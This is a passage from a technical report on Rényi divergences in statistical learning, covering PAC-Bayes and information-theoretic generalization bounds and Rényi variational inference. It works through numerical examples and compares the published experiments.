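In the running example, the posterior barely overlaps the prior, so TV is 0.97 and the factor √TV makes almost no difference. For the spread posterior with w = 1/100, the Rényi penalty is infinite at every order above about 1.0001.

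Kuzborskij and colleagues also prove a bound that shrinks faster when the loss has small variance. It multiplies ZCP by the square root of a term containing a Rényi divergence. They state the theorem for orders between 0 and 1, but their asymptotic results set the order to 1 + 1/ln n, which is 1.11 for n = 10,000 observations. With the spread posterior at w = 1/100, this term stays infinite until n exceeds e^9,999, so the improvement is purely asymptotic in that example.

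### The data-processing framework

Another route starts from events instead of averages. If φ is 1 on some event E and 0 elsewhere, the Hölder inequality becomes

Q(E) ≤ (P(E) × e^(D_α(Q‖P)))^(1/s)

Guan, Farokhi and Zhu (2025), in *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds*, derive this from the data-processing inequality by recording only whether E happened. (They use the letters P and Q the other way round.) They apply it to the joint distribution of data and predictor. E is the event that the kl gap exceeds ln(1/δ)/n, which has probability at most δ when the predictor does not depend on the data. For the comparison they use a posterior that always picks the predictor with the largest gap. For a finite class in which every predictor has a prior probability of at least P_min, the result holds for all predictors at once:

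kl(training loss ‖ risk) ≤ ( ln(1/P_min) + (α/(α − 1)) ln(1/δ) ) / n

If the posterior is concentrated on one predictor h, its Rényi divergence from the prior P is ln(1/P(h)) at every order. Raising the order therefore reduces the factor in front of ln(1/δ) without increasing the divergence. In the limit of infinite order, under a uniform prior, the bound becomes the classical Occam's razor bound, with numerator ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ). The KL bound for the same posterior has the extra term ln(2√n).

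Guan and colleagues test this on 50 random linear classifiers in two dimensions, with a uniform prior, 97.5% confidence and 100 to 1,600 examples. At 1,600 examples, the formulas give numerators of 12.0 for KL, 11.3 at order 2, 8.0 at order 10 and 7.6 as the order goes to infinity. They describe the order-2 bound as the loosest and nearly equal to the KL bound for large samples. But by the formulas, it equals the KL bound at 400 examples and is tighter for larger samples.

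The advantage is confined to finite classes and depends on the posterior. Suppose the prior is uniform over 1,000 predictors and the learner has 10,000 observations. If the posterior spreads evenly over more than 2√n = 200 predictors, the KL bound is tighter than even the infinite-order one, which does not tighten as the posterior spreads. An uneven prior also favours KL. If the prior gives one predictor a probability of 1/2 and splits the rest equally among the others, the numerator for that predictor at 95% confidence is 9.0 under KL and 10.6 at infinite order, because the infinite-order bound uses P_min, the probability of the least likely predictor. For a continuous prior, P_min is zero and the theorem gives no useful bound. The infinite-order result also matches a bound known since 1987, so the framework rederives that bound without improving it.

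Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure*, sharpen the event inequality by keeping the term for the event not happening. If an event has prior probability 0.001 and the order-2 divergence is 1, the Hölder form bounds its posterior probability by 0.052, and theirs bounds it by 0.042. They also give a PAC-Bayes bound for unbounded losses with Gaussian-like tails, whereas Guan and colleagues require losses between 0 and 1. This bound depends on the logarithm of the power divergence, so it doesn't blow up as the chi-squared bound does. With the divergences from the running example, it allows a gap of 0.107 at order 2 and 0.061 at order 1.2, which is still twice what the KL bound allows. Liu and colleagues leave open how tight their bounds are for practical algorithms.

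### Choosing the order

Each of these theorems holds for one order fixed before seeing the data. If a learner computes the bound at many orders and reports the smallest, the stated confidence is no longer guaranteed, because the bounds at different orders can fail on different samples. The order may depend on anything known beforehand, such as the sample size, the confidence level or the number of predictors, as in Alquier and Guedj's choice of s.

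To choose the order after seeing the data, the learner can fix a grid of G orders and prove the bound for each at confidence 1 − δ/G. Viallard and colleagues choose among priors in a similar way, which adds a term to their bound that depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. In the bound of Bégin and colleagues, the grid multiplies the allowed value of Δ by G^(1/s), which is small near order 1 and large at order 2.

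A grid of ten orders, 1 + 1/2, 1 + 1/4 and so on down to 1 + 1/1,024, covers KL penalties up to about 1,000. In the running example, the best order in the grid is 1.0625, and correcting for the choice among ten orders raises its allowance from 0.0267 to 0.0285. This is still below the 0.0302 of the standard KL bound, but above the 0.0276 that the KL bound gives with a multiplier fixed in advance.

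The best order also depends on which theorem the learner uses. With the same normal distributions, the single-draw bound is tightest near order 1.6, because its confidence term, 3.7 × (2α − 1)/(α − 1), falls from 44 at order 1.1 to 11 at order 2.

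## When do Rényi measures of information beat mutual information?

PAC-Bayes bounds penalize the divergence between a prior and the posterior that one dataset produced. A related family of bounds penalizes the dependence between a learning algorithm's output and its training data. An algorithm that ignores its data cannot overfit, and one whose output contains little information about the data can overfit only a little on average.

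Let S be a training set of n independent examples and W the algorithm's output, such as a predictor or its weights. Their joint distribution describes training. The product distribution keeps the marginal distributions of S and W but makes the two independent, as if the learner measured its training loss on data that played no part in training. Under the product distribution, the average gap between risk and training loss is zero, so any average gap comes from the difference between the two distributions. In this section, the joint distribution is the first argument of each divergence, and the order is the exponent on the joint distribution.

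### The mutual-information bound

The mutual information I(S;W) is the KL divergence from the joint distribution to the product. A loss is σ-sub-Gaussian if its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, in the sense that

ln E[e^(λ(loss − risk))] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every λ

Any loss between 0 and 1 satisfies this with σ = 1/2. Aolin Xu and Maxim Raginsky proved in 2017 that if the loss of every fixed predictor is σ-sub-Gaussian, then

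|average gap| ≤ √(2σ² I(S;W)/n)

The training loss is an average over n examples, so the gap of a fixed predictor is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ/√n. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality then gives λ × average gap ≤ I(S;W) + λ²σ²/(2n), and choosing the best λ gives average gap ≤ σ√(2I(S;W)/n). If an algorithm picks one of 1,000 predictors, I(S;W) is at most ln 1,000 ≈ 6.91. With 1,000 examples and a loss between 0 and 1, for which σ = 1/2, the average gap is then at most 0.059.

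This bound can be infinite, just as the KL penalty was for a learner that reports the mean of its data. A later version avoids this for the mean by averaging √(2σ² I(W;Z_i)) over the individual examples Z_i. With 1,000 normal observations, each I(W;Z_i) is only 0.0005. But these terms are also infinite if the output sometimes equals one of the examples, as the maximum or the median does.

Mutual information also gives weak guarantees for a single run. For losses between 0 and 1, one such bound is

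P(|gap| > η) ≤ (I(S;W) + ln 2) / (2nη² − ln 2)

With a mutual-information bound, reducing the failure probability δ tenfold requires about ten times as much data. A better proof would not help much, because mutual information is an average that rare failures barely raise. Suppose a learner outputs a fixed predictor in 95% of runs, and in the other 5% picks whichever of 1,000 classifiers, all no better than chance, did best on 1,000 training examples. The mutual information is only 0.35 nats, but in those 5% of runs the learner overfits by about 0.05, roughly three standard deviations of a single classifier's training loss.

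### Sibson's information and maximal leakage

Robin Sibson's information of order α replaces KL by the Rényi divergence and lets the second distribution for W vary:

I_α(S,W) = the lowest value over distributions R of D_α(joint ‖ P_S × R)

The best R is the power mean of the output distributions P(w|S), the same rule that gave the best prediction under an alpha-divergence. For discrete outputs this leads to

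I_α(S,W) = (α/(α − 1)) ln Σ_w (E_S[P(w|S)^α])^(1/α)

At order 1 this is the mutual information, and it never falls as the order rises. For a deterministic algorithm it equals the Rényi entropy of order 1/α of the output. As the order goes to infinity, it tends to the maximal leakage

L(S→W) = ln Σ_w max_s P(w|s)

Maximal leakage comes from computer security. It is the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing W can multiply someone's chance of guessing any feature of S correctly.

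Esposito, Gastpar and Issa (2019), in *Generalization Error Bounds Via Rényi-, f-Divergences and Maximal Leakage*, turn these measures into guarantees for a single run. For each fixed output, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a gap above η to 2e^(−nη²/(2σ²)). A Hölder change of measure from the product to the joint distribution then gives, at every order above 1,

P(|gap| > η) ≤ (2e^(−nη²/(2σ²)) × e^(I_α(S,W)))^((α−1)/α)

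Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for η gives the allowed gap:

η² = (2σ²/n) × (I_α(S,W) + ln 2 + (α/(α − 1)) ln(1/δ))

Raising the order increases the information term and reduces the confidence term. At order 1 the bound on the probability is 1, so this argument gives no useful bound for mutual information.

The table applies the formula to two deterministic learners that each choose among 1,000 predictors, with 1,000 examples, 95% confidence and a loss between 0 and 1. The first picks each predictor equally often. The second picks the same predictor for 99% of datasets and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the others.

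| Order | Confidence term | Information, even use | Gap, even use | Information, uneven use | Gap, uneven use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 32.95 | 6.91 | 0.142 | 0.21 | 0.130 |
| 1.5 | 8.99 | 6.91 | 0.091 | 1.13 | 0.074 |
| 2 | 5.99 | 6.91 | 0.082 | 2.85 | 0.069 |
| 4 | 3.99 | 6.91 | 0.076 | 5.40 | 0.071 |
| ∞ (leakage) | 3.00 | 6.91 | 0.073 | 6.91 | 0.073 |

The mutual-information bound allows a gap of 0.276 for the first learner and 0.092 for the second. Maximal leakage allows 0.073 for both, which is exactly the union bound over 1,000 predictors, as it is for any finite class when every predictor is a possible output. A finite order helps only when the learner chooses most of the predictors only rarely, and here it improves the bound by 5%. Esposito and colleagues suspect that order 2 is a good compromise but leave the best choice open.

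Unlike in the PAC-Bayes bounds, one can choose the best order without lowering the confidence level, because each order bounds the same fixed probability and none of the quantities depends on the observed sample. In practice, I_α is hard to calculate because it depends on the unknown distribution of the data. Maximal leakage depends on that distribution only through which datasets are possible, so one can often calculate it from the algorithm alone.

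### Where leakage is useful

Adding noise to the output keeps the leakage finite. If an algorithm releases a number between 0 and 1 with Laplace noise of scale b, its leakage is ln(1 + 1/b), or 3.0 for b = 0.05. Further processing of the output cannot increase the leakage. When an analyst runs several analyses and lets each result guide the next, the limits on their leakages add, provided each limit holds whatever the earlier results were.

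Statistical testing is a special case. If an analyst chooses which test to run after looking at the data, the probability of a false discovery is at most e^L times the significance level, where L is the leakage. A choice among 20 tests leaks at most ln 20, so the Bonferroni-corrected level of 0.05/20 keeps this probability at or below 5%.

Esposito and colleagues also treat a countably infinite list of predictors, where the union bound with equal weights fails. Given n examples, their algorithm adds exponential noise with mean i^1.1/n^(1/3) to the training loss of predictor i and picks the predictor with the lowest total. At 95% confidence, their bound on the gap between training loss and risk is 0.24 with 1,000 examples and 0.023 with a million. But at 1,000 examples, the average noise exceeds the largest possible loss for every predictor from the ninth onwards. The gap is small partly because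 the algorithm hardly uses its data, and both its training loss and its risk may be high.

### Sharper inequalities from 2026

The data-processing argument of Liu and colleagues recovers the leakage bound exactly. At order 2, its term for the event not happening makes no visible difference in the even-use example above, but it matters when the information is small. If the order-2 information is 0.1, the term lowers the allowed gap with 1,000 examples from 0.058 to 0.050.

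They also show that a bound with the chi-squared divergence can be tighter than one with leakage for algorithms that add Gaussian or Laplace noise. Suppose an algorithm releases the average of 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1 with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05. The leakage is 2.2 because it covers every possible average between 0 and 1. The real average has a standard deviation of at most about 0.016, so the chi-squared divergence is only about 0.1. At 95% confidence, the chi-squared bound on the gap is 0.050 and the leakage bound is 0.054. At 99.9% confidence, the leakage bound is tighter, at 0.070 compared with 0.078, because the chi-squared bound contains the square root of the event's probability under independence. These figures are upper bounds and do not show how much the algorithm actually overfits.

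Rényi measures of order above 1 fail for algorithms with a small chance of revealing an example exactly. Approximate differential privacy permits such algorithms, because it requires only that changing one example alter the probability of any set of outputs by at most a factor e^ε plus a small constant. Liu and colleagues note that leakage and the power divergences can then be infinite. They instead use the hockey-stick divergence, the integral of p − γq over the outcomes where it is positive. Here q is the product distribution, and only probability in excess of γq counts, so a rare exact copy adds little. Their bound contains unspecified constants, so it gives the rate at which the gap shrinks with sample size but no numerical limit on the gap at a particular size.

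### Orders between 0 and 1

Rare copying makes mutual information infinite too, and no order above 1 can help because Sibson's information grows with the order. Aminian, Masiha and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Algorithm Generalization Error Bounds via Auxiliary Distributions*, go below order 1. They compare both the joint and the product distribution with a third distribution R and add the two errors. The best R is proportional to joint^α × product^(1−α), the same compromise distribution that links the Rényi divergence to two KLs. The bound is

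|average gap| ≤ average over i of √( 2(ασ² + (1 − α)γ²) D_α(joint of W and Z_i ‖ their product) / α )

Here the loss must be σ-sub-Gaussian under the product distribution and γ-sub-Gaussian under the joint distribution. The second condition is hard to check unless the loss is bounded, because it concerns the loss on training examples after training. As the order rises to 1, the bound becomes the mutual-information bound for individual examples. As the order falls to 0, mutual information is replaced by lautum information, which is the same KL divergence with its arguments swapped. The paper's definition puts the exponent on the product distribution, but these limits hold only if it is on the joint distribution.

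The drawback of the Rényi bound is the factor 1/α. Since D_α never exceeds the mutual information, for a bounded loss the order-1/2 bound is at most √2 times the mutual-information bound, and it can be much smaller. For example, suppose W is the largest of 1,000 observations drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. W equals any given observation with probability 1/1,000, so each I(W;Z_i) is infinite. But the order-1/2 Rényi divergence is 0.0020, and for a loss between 0 and 1 the average gap is at most 0.045.

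Rounding the observations makes the mutual information finite without changing the problem much. With six decimal places, the mutual-information bound is 0.059 and the order-1/2 bound is 0.044. With four decimal places, the bounds are 0.035 and 0.038, so mutual information is slightly better. All four bounds are loose, since the total variation distance between the unrounded joint and product distributions limits the average gap to 0.0014.

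Orders below 1 do not help when the output always reveals an example, because the joint and product distributions then have no overlap and the Rényi divergence is infinite at every order. Aminian and colleagues test their bounds on W = tZ_1 + (1 − t)Z_2, a weighted mean of two normal observations, with a capped squared error as the loss. They state that the Rényi bound stays finite as t goes to 0, where W becomes Z_2, but for these normal distributions it goes to infinity, as the mutual-information bound does. At t = 1/2, where the dependence is spread over all outcomes, the mutual-information bound is tighter, at 0.42 times the cap compared with 0.46 for the order-1/2 bound. The actual gap is about 0.08.

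The same paper derives a bound from the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is always finite. In the example of the largest observation, this bound is 0.037, while the Rényi bound is 0.045. In the test with two normal observations, a version with weight 0.75 on the product distribution is tighter than the mutual information bound throughout. However, a finite bound can still be uninformative. When the distributions do not overlap, the equal-weight bound is 1.18 times the range of the loss, and no gap can exceed that range.

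Conditional mutual information, due to Steinke and Zakynthinou, also avoids infinite values. A fair coin selects the training example from each of n pairs, and the measure is how much the output reveals about the coins given all 2n examples. It never exceeds n ln 2, so there is no need to replace KL if the only goal is a finite quantity.

### What a degraded observation costs

Orders below 1 also appear in a problem without a learning algorithm. Omanwar, Alajaji and Linder (2025), in *Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures*, consider someone who predicts Y from Z, a noisy version of X, instead of from X itself. The excess minimum risk is the extra expected loss of the best possible predictor. For a loss between 0 and 1 and any order between 0 and 1, they prove

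excess minimum risk ≤ √( D_α(P(X|Y,Z) ‖ P(X|Z)) / (2α) )

with the divergence averaged over Y and Z. At order 1 the divergence becomes I(X;Y) − I(Z;Y), the information about Y that the degradation destroys. For unbounded losses they assume sub-Gaussian tails, but the parameter may vary with Y, which earlier bounds of this type did not allow.

Suppose X is uniform between 0 and 1, and Y copies X with probability 10% and is otherwise an independent draw. Let Z carry no information, and let the loss be 0 for a prediction within a tiny tolerance of Y and 1 otherwise. Observing X rather than Z lowers the best possible loss by 0.1. The mutual-information bound on this reduction is infinite, while the Rényi bound is 0.32 at order 1/2 and falls to 0.23 as the order approaches 0. Mutual information can give the tighter bound when Y depends weakly on X for every outcome. Omanwar and colleagues also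 report that the Rényi bound is tighter only for some orders in their numerical examples.

### Heavy-tailed losses

If a loss has finite variance but no exponential moment, its averages under two distributions can differ by any amount even when the KL divergence between the distributions is small. Suppose a loss is 2,447 with probability 1.7 in ten million and zero otherwise, so its variance is 1. Raising that probability to 1% increases the average loss by 24, but the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old is only 0.1 nats. The order-2 Rényi divergence is 6.4 nats, which is large enough to allow a change of that size.

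Esposito and colleagues point out that their Hölder argument also works for averages of nonnegative functions. At order 2 it gives

average of |gap| ≤ e^(I_2(S,W)/2) × √(v/n)

where v is the largest variance of the loss under any single predictor.

This generality makes the bound looser. With variance 1 and 1,000 examples, the bound is 0.10 for a choice among 10 predictors and 1.0 for a choice among 1,000. If the loss is 1-sub-Gaussian, the mutual information bounds are 0.068 and 0.118, respectively. A moderate fourth moment allows order 4/3, which lowers the bound for 1,000 predictors to about 0.23, still twice the sub-Gaussian bound.

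## What does the order do in variational inference?

In the bounds above, a divergence limits how much a learner can overfit. In variational inference, the divergence between the posterior P and its approximation Q is the objective, and the usual choice is reverse KL, mainly because it is easy to compute. Let f(θ) be the prior density of the parameters θ times the likelihood of the data, so that the posterior density is p = f/Z. The constant Z is also called the evidence, because it is the probability that the model gives to the data. For θ drawn from Q, define the weight w = f/q, which equals Z × p/q. Then

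E_Q[ln w] = ln Z − KL(Q‖P)

An algorithm can estimate the left side from samples of Q without knowing Z, and raising the left side lowers the reverse KL. It is called the evidence lower bound because it never exceeds ln Z. Practitioners use it to fit Q and, as a stand-in for ln Z, to set the model's own parameters, such as a noise level.

### The variational Rényi bound

Li and Turner (2016), in *Rényi Divergence Variational Inference*, replace the average logarithm with the logarithm of an average power:

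L_α = (1/α) ln E_Q[w^α]

Substituting w = Z × p/q turns the average into Z^α times the affinity, so

L_α = ln Z − ((1 − α)/α) D_α(P‖Q)

Z again separates from the term that depends on Q, so at any fixed order between 0 and 1, the Q that maximises L_α minimises both the Rényi divergence and the power divergence from the posterior. Li and Turner put the exponent on the approximation, so their order a equals 1 − α in this report's notation.

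L_α never falls as the order rises, because it is the logarithm of a power mean of the weights. It passes through several known objectives:

| Order on the posterior | Li and Turner's order | Objective | Relation to ln Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | ∞ | ln of the smallest weight | Lower bound |
| 0 | 1 | E_Q[ln w] | Usual lower bound |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 ln E_Q[√w] | Tighter lower bound |
| 1 | 0 | ln E_Q[w] | Equal, if Q covers the posterior |
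| 2 | −1 | ½ ln E_Q[w²] | Upper bound |
| ∞ | −∞ | ln of the largest weight | Upper bound |

At order 1 the bound equals ln Z for every Q whose support covers that of P, so maximising it does not favour any of them. Just below order 1, the bound falls short of ln Z by about (1 − α) KL(P‖Q), and as α rises to 1 the Q that maximises the bound approaches the minimiser of forward KL.

At order 2 the objective is ln Z + ½ ln(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the posterior from Q. Adji Dieng and co-authors fit Q by minimising this upper bound on the log evidence, ln Z. Combined with a lower bound, it gives a range that contains ln Z, which could help in comparing models. But an upper bound is a poor objective for fitting the model's parameters, because minimising it can also lower the evidence.

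The order affects estimates of model parameters because the gap between the bound and the log marginal likelihood varies with those parameters. In a regression example, Li and Turner approximate a correlated posterior with independent coordinates. The usual bound is tight when the noise level is very large, so maximising it favours too high a noise level. At order 1/2, the gap varies less with the noise level, and the estimate is less biased.

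Most models require a further approximation, because nobody can compute E_Q[w^α] exactly. Li and Turner draw K samples from Q and use

(1/α) ln( (w_1^α + … + w_K^α) / K )

At order 1, this is the objective of the importance-weighted autoencoder of Burda and co-authors. With one sample, the expression reduces to ln w at every order, so its expected value is the usual bound. At any positive order, the expected value rises towards L_α as the number of samples K grows. The objective therefore depends on both the order and the number of samples.

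### Two correlated coordinates

Let the posterior be a two-dimensional normal distribution with mean zero, unit variances and correlation 0.9. The simple family consists of normal distributions with independent coordinates. By symmetry, the best fit gives both coordinates the same variance v.

Minka's condition says that at the best fit, each coordinate must have the same variance under Q as under the hybrid density proportional to p^α q^(1−α). The posterior's precision matrix, the inverse of its covariance matrix, has 1/0.19 on the diagonal and −0.9/0.19 off it. The hybrid's precision matrix therefore has α/0.19 + (1 − α)/v on the diagonal and −0.9α/0.19 off it. Inverting this matrix, setting the resulting variance equal to v and simplifying gives

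αv² + (1 − 2α)v − 0.19(1 − α) = 0

At order 0 this gives v = 0.19. At order 1/2 it gives v² = 0.19, so v = 0.436, and at order 1, v = 1. The table also lists three consequences of each fit. The entropy error is the entropy of the fit minus that of the posterior. The coverage is the true posterior probability of the fit's central 95% interval for one coordinate.

| Order | Fitted variance | Entropy error | Coverage of the 95% interval | Bound minus ln Z |
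|---|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | 0.100 | −1.47 | 46% | −1.47 |
| 0 (reverse KL) | 0.190 | −0.83 | 61% | −0.83 |
| 1/4 | 0.253 | −0.54 | 68% | −0.70 |
| 1/2 | 0.436 | 0 | 80% | −0.50 |
| 3/4 | 0.751 | 0.54 | 91% | −0.23 |
| 1 (forward KL) | 1.000 | 0.83 | 95% | 0 |
| 2 | 1.434 | 1.19 | 98% | 0.53 |
| ∞ | 1.900 | 1.47 | 99% | 1.47 |

The posterior is a narrow ridge, and the two extreme variances of the fit are the posterior's variances across the ridge (0.1) and along it (1.9). Changing the order moves the fit's variance from 0.1 to 1.9.

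*Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* proves that no choice of order could avoid a compromise here. When a target has correlated coordinates, an approximation with independent ones can match at most one of the following:

- the variance of each coordinate
- the precision of each coordinate, which for a normal target is one divided by its variance once all other coordinates are known
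- the determinant of the covariance matrix, which for normal distributions fixes the entropy

For normal targets, reverse KL matches the precisions and forward KL matches the variances. The fitted variances rise as the order moves from reverse to forward KL, so exactly one order in between matches the entropy. That order is always 1/2 with two coordinates, but in general it depends on the dimension and the correlations. For ten coordinates with a correlation of 0.9 between every pair, it is about 0.74.

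The right order thus depends on what the user wants to report. Reporting an interval for each parameter requires accurate variances, and the 95% intervals from reverse KL have only 61% coverage in this example. But even forward KL gets the variances of combinations of parameters wrong. The difference between the two coordinates has a variance of 0.2 under the posterior but 2 under the forward KL fit, which ignores the correlation.

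The paper also tests whether the ranking of divergences holds for six other targets: a ten-dimensional normal distribution, a curved two-dimensional one, and four Bayesian models with 10 to 103 unknowns. The entropies followed the predicted order for all six targets, but the variances did for only three, and failures were more common in high dimensions. For orders 0.1 and 1/2, the optimisation was stable only on the low-dimensional targets, so the paper reports those orders only there. It used 10,000 samples at every step.

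### Many small divergences

The variational Rényi bound compares Q with the whole posterior at once. Power expectation propagation, due to Minka, instead applies an order-α divergence to one observation at a time. The posterior is proportional to the prior times one likelihood factor per observation. The algorithm replaces each factor with a simple function, its site, and repeats four steps for each observation:

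1. Divide Q by the site raised to the power α, which removes part of that observation's approximate contribution.
2. Multiply the result by the exact likelihood factor raised to the power α.
3. Choose a new Q with the same moments, such as mean and variance, as this mixed distribution.
4. Work out the new site from the change in Q.

Step 3 minimises an order-α divergence from a target that contains one exact factor and approximations to the rest. At order 1 the method is ordinary expectation propagation, and as the order falls to 0 it becomes variational inference with reverse KL. Working locally has an advantage when the posterior has many peaks, because a global fit at a high order spreads over all the peaks and the gaps between them.

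Power expectation propagation has to store one site per observation, and it has no general guarantee of convergence. Black-box alpha, the method of Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, makes all sites equal. This leaves a single objective, which an algorithm can minimise by gradient descent on small batches of data:

constant − ln Z_Q − (1/α) × sum over observations of ln E_Q[(likelihood of the observation / site)^α]

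Z_Q is the normalising constant of Q when Q is written as the prior's exponential form times the sites. The user only has to supply code for the likelihood, since software can compute the gradients.

Li and Turner show that, with N observations, black-box alpha at order β approximates their global bound, which uses the divergence from the whole posterior, at order β/N. With 50,000 observations, an order of 1/2 in black-box alpha corresponds to a global order of 0.00001, which is almost reverse KL. A result for order 1/2 in one framework is therefore not evidence about order 1/2 in the other.

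Tying the sites also introduces an error. When the simple family contains the exact posterior, variational inference on the full data recovers it, but black-box alpha may not, because it averages the moments of the mixed distributions over observations. Hernández-Lobato and colleagues expect this error to shrink as the data grow, since each observation then changes Q very little.

### Does any order win?

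Li and Turner compared five orders on ten regression datasets. Each model was a neural network with one hidden layer and a normal prior on its weights, and Q was a normal distribution with independent coordinates. Each gradient used 100 samples from Q, or 10 for the two largest datasets. Most datasets had 20 random splits into training and test data. The table gives the average rank of each order over the datasets, where 1 is best, with standard errors between 0.3 and 0.5.

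| Order | Rank on test log-likelihood | Rank on prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 2.80 | 3.40 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.70 |
| 1/2 | 2.20 | 3.20 |
| 0 (reverse KL) | 3.20 | 2.40 |
| −∞ | 3.80 | 2.30 |

Order 1/2 ranks best on log-likelihood, and the lowest orders rank best on prediction error. Li and Turner conclude that low orders favour accurate point predictions and high orders favour well-calibrated uncertainty.

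The ranks don't show how large the differences are, though. Order 1/2 and reverse KL differ by at most 0.06 nats per test point on eight of the ten datasets, but reverse KL is much better on the other two. Its average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) is 0.77 compared with 1.40 on a dataset about the energy use of buildings, and −6.49 compared with −3.58 on one about naval equipment. Averaged over all ten datasets, reverse KL scores 1.09 and order 1/2 scores 1.43, so which one does better depends on whether one averages ranks or scores.

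Li and Turner also optimized an approximation of the bound L_α in these experiments. To train on small batches, they replaced the likelihood of the full dataset with the average likelihood of a batch, raised to the power of the number of data points in the full dataset. At orders other than 0, averaging this objective over batches does not give the original bound.

Their other experiment used variational autoencoders, which learn to generate data such as images from a few hidden variables. One network produces an image from the hidden variables, and another outputs Q, an approximate posterior over the hidden variables, for each image. The aim is to give new images a high probability, so a tight bound on the evidence matters more than the width of Q. Here are the test log-likelihoods per image, where higher is better:

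| Dataset, hidden layers and samples | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey Face, 1 layer, 5 samples | 1322.96 | 1380.30 | 1377.40 |
| Caltech 101 Silhouettes, 1 layer, 50 samples | −119.61 | −117.21 | −117.10 |
| MNIST digits, 1 layer, 50 samples | −86.35 | −84.80 | −84.81 |
| MNIST digits, 2 layers, 50 samples | −84.78 | −83.05 | −83.44 |
| OMNIGLOT characters, 2 layers, 50 samples | −106.30 | −103.25 | −103.72 |

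Orders 1 and ∞ beat reverse KL on every dataset and score close to each other. Order 1/2 does worse than order 1. It scores 1374.64 on Frey Face. On one-layer MNIST with five samples, it scores −85.50, compared with −85.41 for order 1 and −86.47 for reverse KL.

At order ∞, the algorithm takes the gradient from only the sample with the largest weight. This works about as well as order 1 because one sample tends to have most of the weight anyway. With 50 samples on Frey Face, the largest weight was more than 75% of the total. Using only that sample cut the time per pass through the data from 29.0 to 9.7 seconds on a CPU.

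Hernández-Lobato and colleagues ran black-box alpha on two larger problems, with 20 random initialisations each. The MNIST task was to classify handwritten digits. The molecule task was to predict how efficiently organic molecules would convert sunlight into power, with 50,000 molecules for training and 10,000 for testing. Both networks had two hidden layers of 400 units.

| Local order | MNIST errors | Molecule prediction error | Molecule test log-likelihood |
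|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.51% | 1.28 | −0.93 |
| 1/2 | 1.44% | 1.08 | −0.74 |
| One in a million | 1.36% | 1.13 | −1.39 |
| 0 (reverse KL) | 1.36% | 1.14 | −1.38 |
| −1 | 1.33% | | |

Order 1/2 performs best on the molecules, but a negative order performs best on the digits. The molecule result may be partly due to the experiment's setup, which fixed the noise variance at 0.16, a standard deviation of 0.4, although the predictions were off by more than 1. Only a wide posterior could make up for a noise variance that was too small, and higher orders give wider posteriors. In regressions on smaller datasets, where each method learned the noise level, no order was consistently best, although order 1/2 did well overall. In probit regression, a simpler classification model, the log-likelihoods were almost identical across orders on three of four datasets, and order 1 did best on the fourth.

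Neither paper gives a rule for choosing the order in advance. Both report test results for a handful of values. Li and Turner suggest trying several orders on validation data, which multiplies the computation needed for training, and they note that the best order may change as a dataset grows. Hernández-Lobato and colleagues leave it to future work to find a theory or an automatic method for choosing the order. Someone who picks the order with the best test score and then quotes that score will overstate that order's advantage.

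### The bias of a sampled bound

These experiments depend on sampling, which changes the effective order. Because the logarithm is concave, the expected logarithm of a sample average is below the logarithm of the true average. At positive orders, the sampled bound is therefore below L_α on average.

The gradient has a similar bias. For samples θ_1, …, θ_K from Q, Li and Turner estimate it as

sum over k of (w_k^α / sum over j of w_j^α) × gradient of ln w_k

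The weights are the powers (p/q)^α from the gradient of the power divergence, rescaled to sum to one. With a single sample, the normalised weight is 1 whatever the order, so the algorithm minimises reverse KL. Li and Turner conjecture that, at any order, using few samples brings the result closer to that of minimising reverse KL. If the best order for the exact bound is positive, they therefore advise using a somewhat higher one.

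How much this matters depends on how unequal the weights are. Hernández-Lobato and colleagues measured the gradient bias for black-box alpha on a small housing dataset:

| Samples from Q | Bias at order 1 | Bias at order 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.277 | 0.121 |
| 5 | 0.033 | 0.019 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.001 |

Training on small batches gave the gradient a standard deviation between 12 and 14, so the bias was negligible by comparison. But black-box alpha averages only the ratio of one observation's likelihood to its site, which varies much less than the ratio of the entire posterior to Q. These figures therefore do not show that the bias is small for a global divergence.

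Daudel, Benton and colleagues (2022), in *Alpha-divergence Variational Inference Meets Importance Weighted Auto-Encoders*, treat the expected value of the sampled bound as the objective. Li and Turner's gradient estimate is then unbiased, because it is the exact gradient of the sampled expression. The algorithm is the same, but standard theory now guarantees that, under suitable conditions, it converges to an optimum of this objective. For a finite number of samples, that optimum is not the minimiser of the order-α divergence.

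They also work out how the sampled bound falls short of ln Z when K is large and the dimension is fixed. In the convention used here, the shortfall is approximately

((1 − α)/α) D_α(P‖Q) + V/(2αK)

where V is the variance of w^α divided by the square of its mean. Raising the order shrinks the first term, which no amount of sampling can remove, and increases V.

### Weights in high dimensions

V can be very large. Suppose P and Q are normal distributions with unit variance and means a squared distance of 10 apart. The normalised weight p/q has mean 1 under Q and mean square e^10, or about 22,000, so an ordinary average needs about 22,000 samples to bring its standard error down to the size of its mean. Lower orders reduce the relative spread of the weights by raising them to a power α below 1. The mean square of w^α divided by the square of its mean is e^2.5, or about 12, at order 1/2, and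 about 1.1 at order 0.1.

With 100 samples in this example, the approximate shortfall at order 1/2 is 2.5 + 0.11 = 2.61 nats. At order 1, the formula gives 110 nats, which is impossible because the usual bound falls short by only 5. The approximation needs far more than 100 samples to hold there. Another bound by Daudel and colleagues, based on the largest weight, limits the true shortfall at order 1 to at most 1.68 nats. So order 1 gives the tighter bound here, even though its weights vary more.

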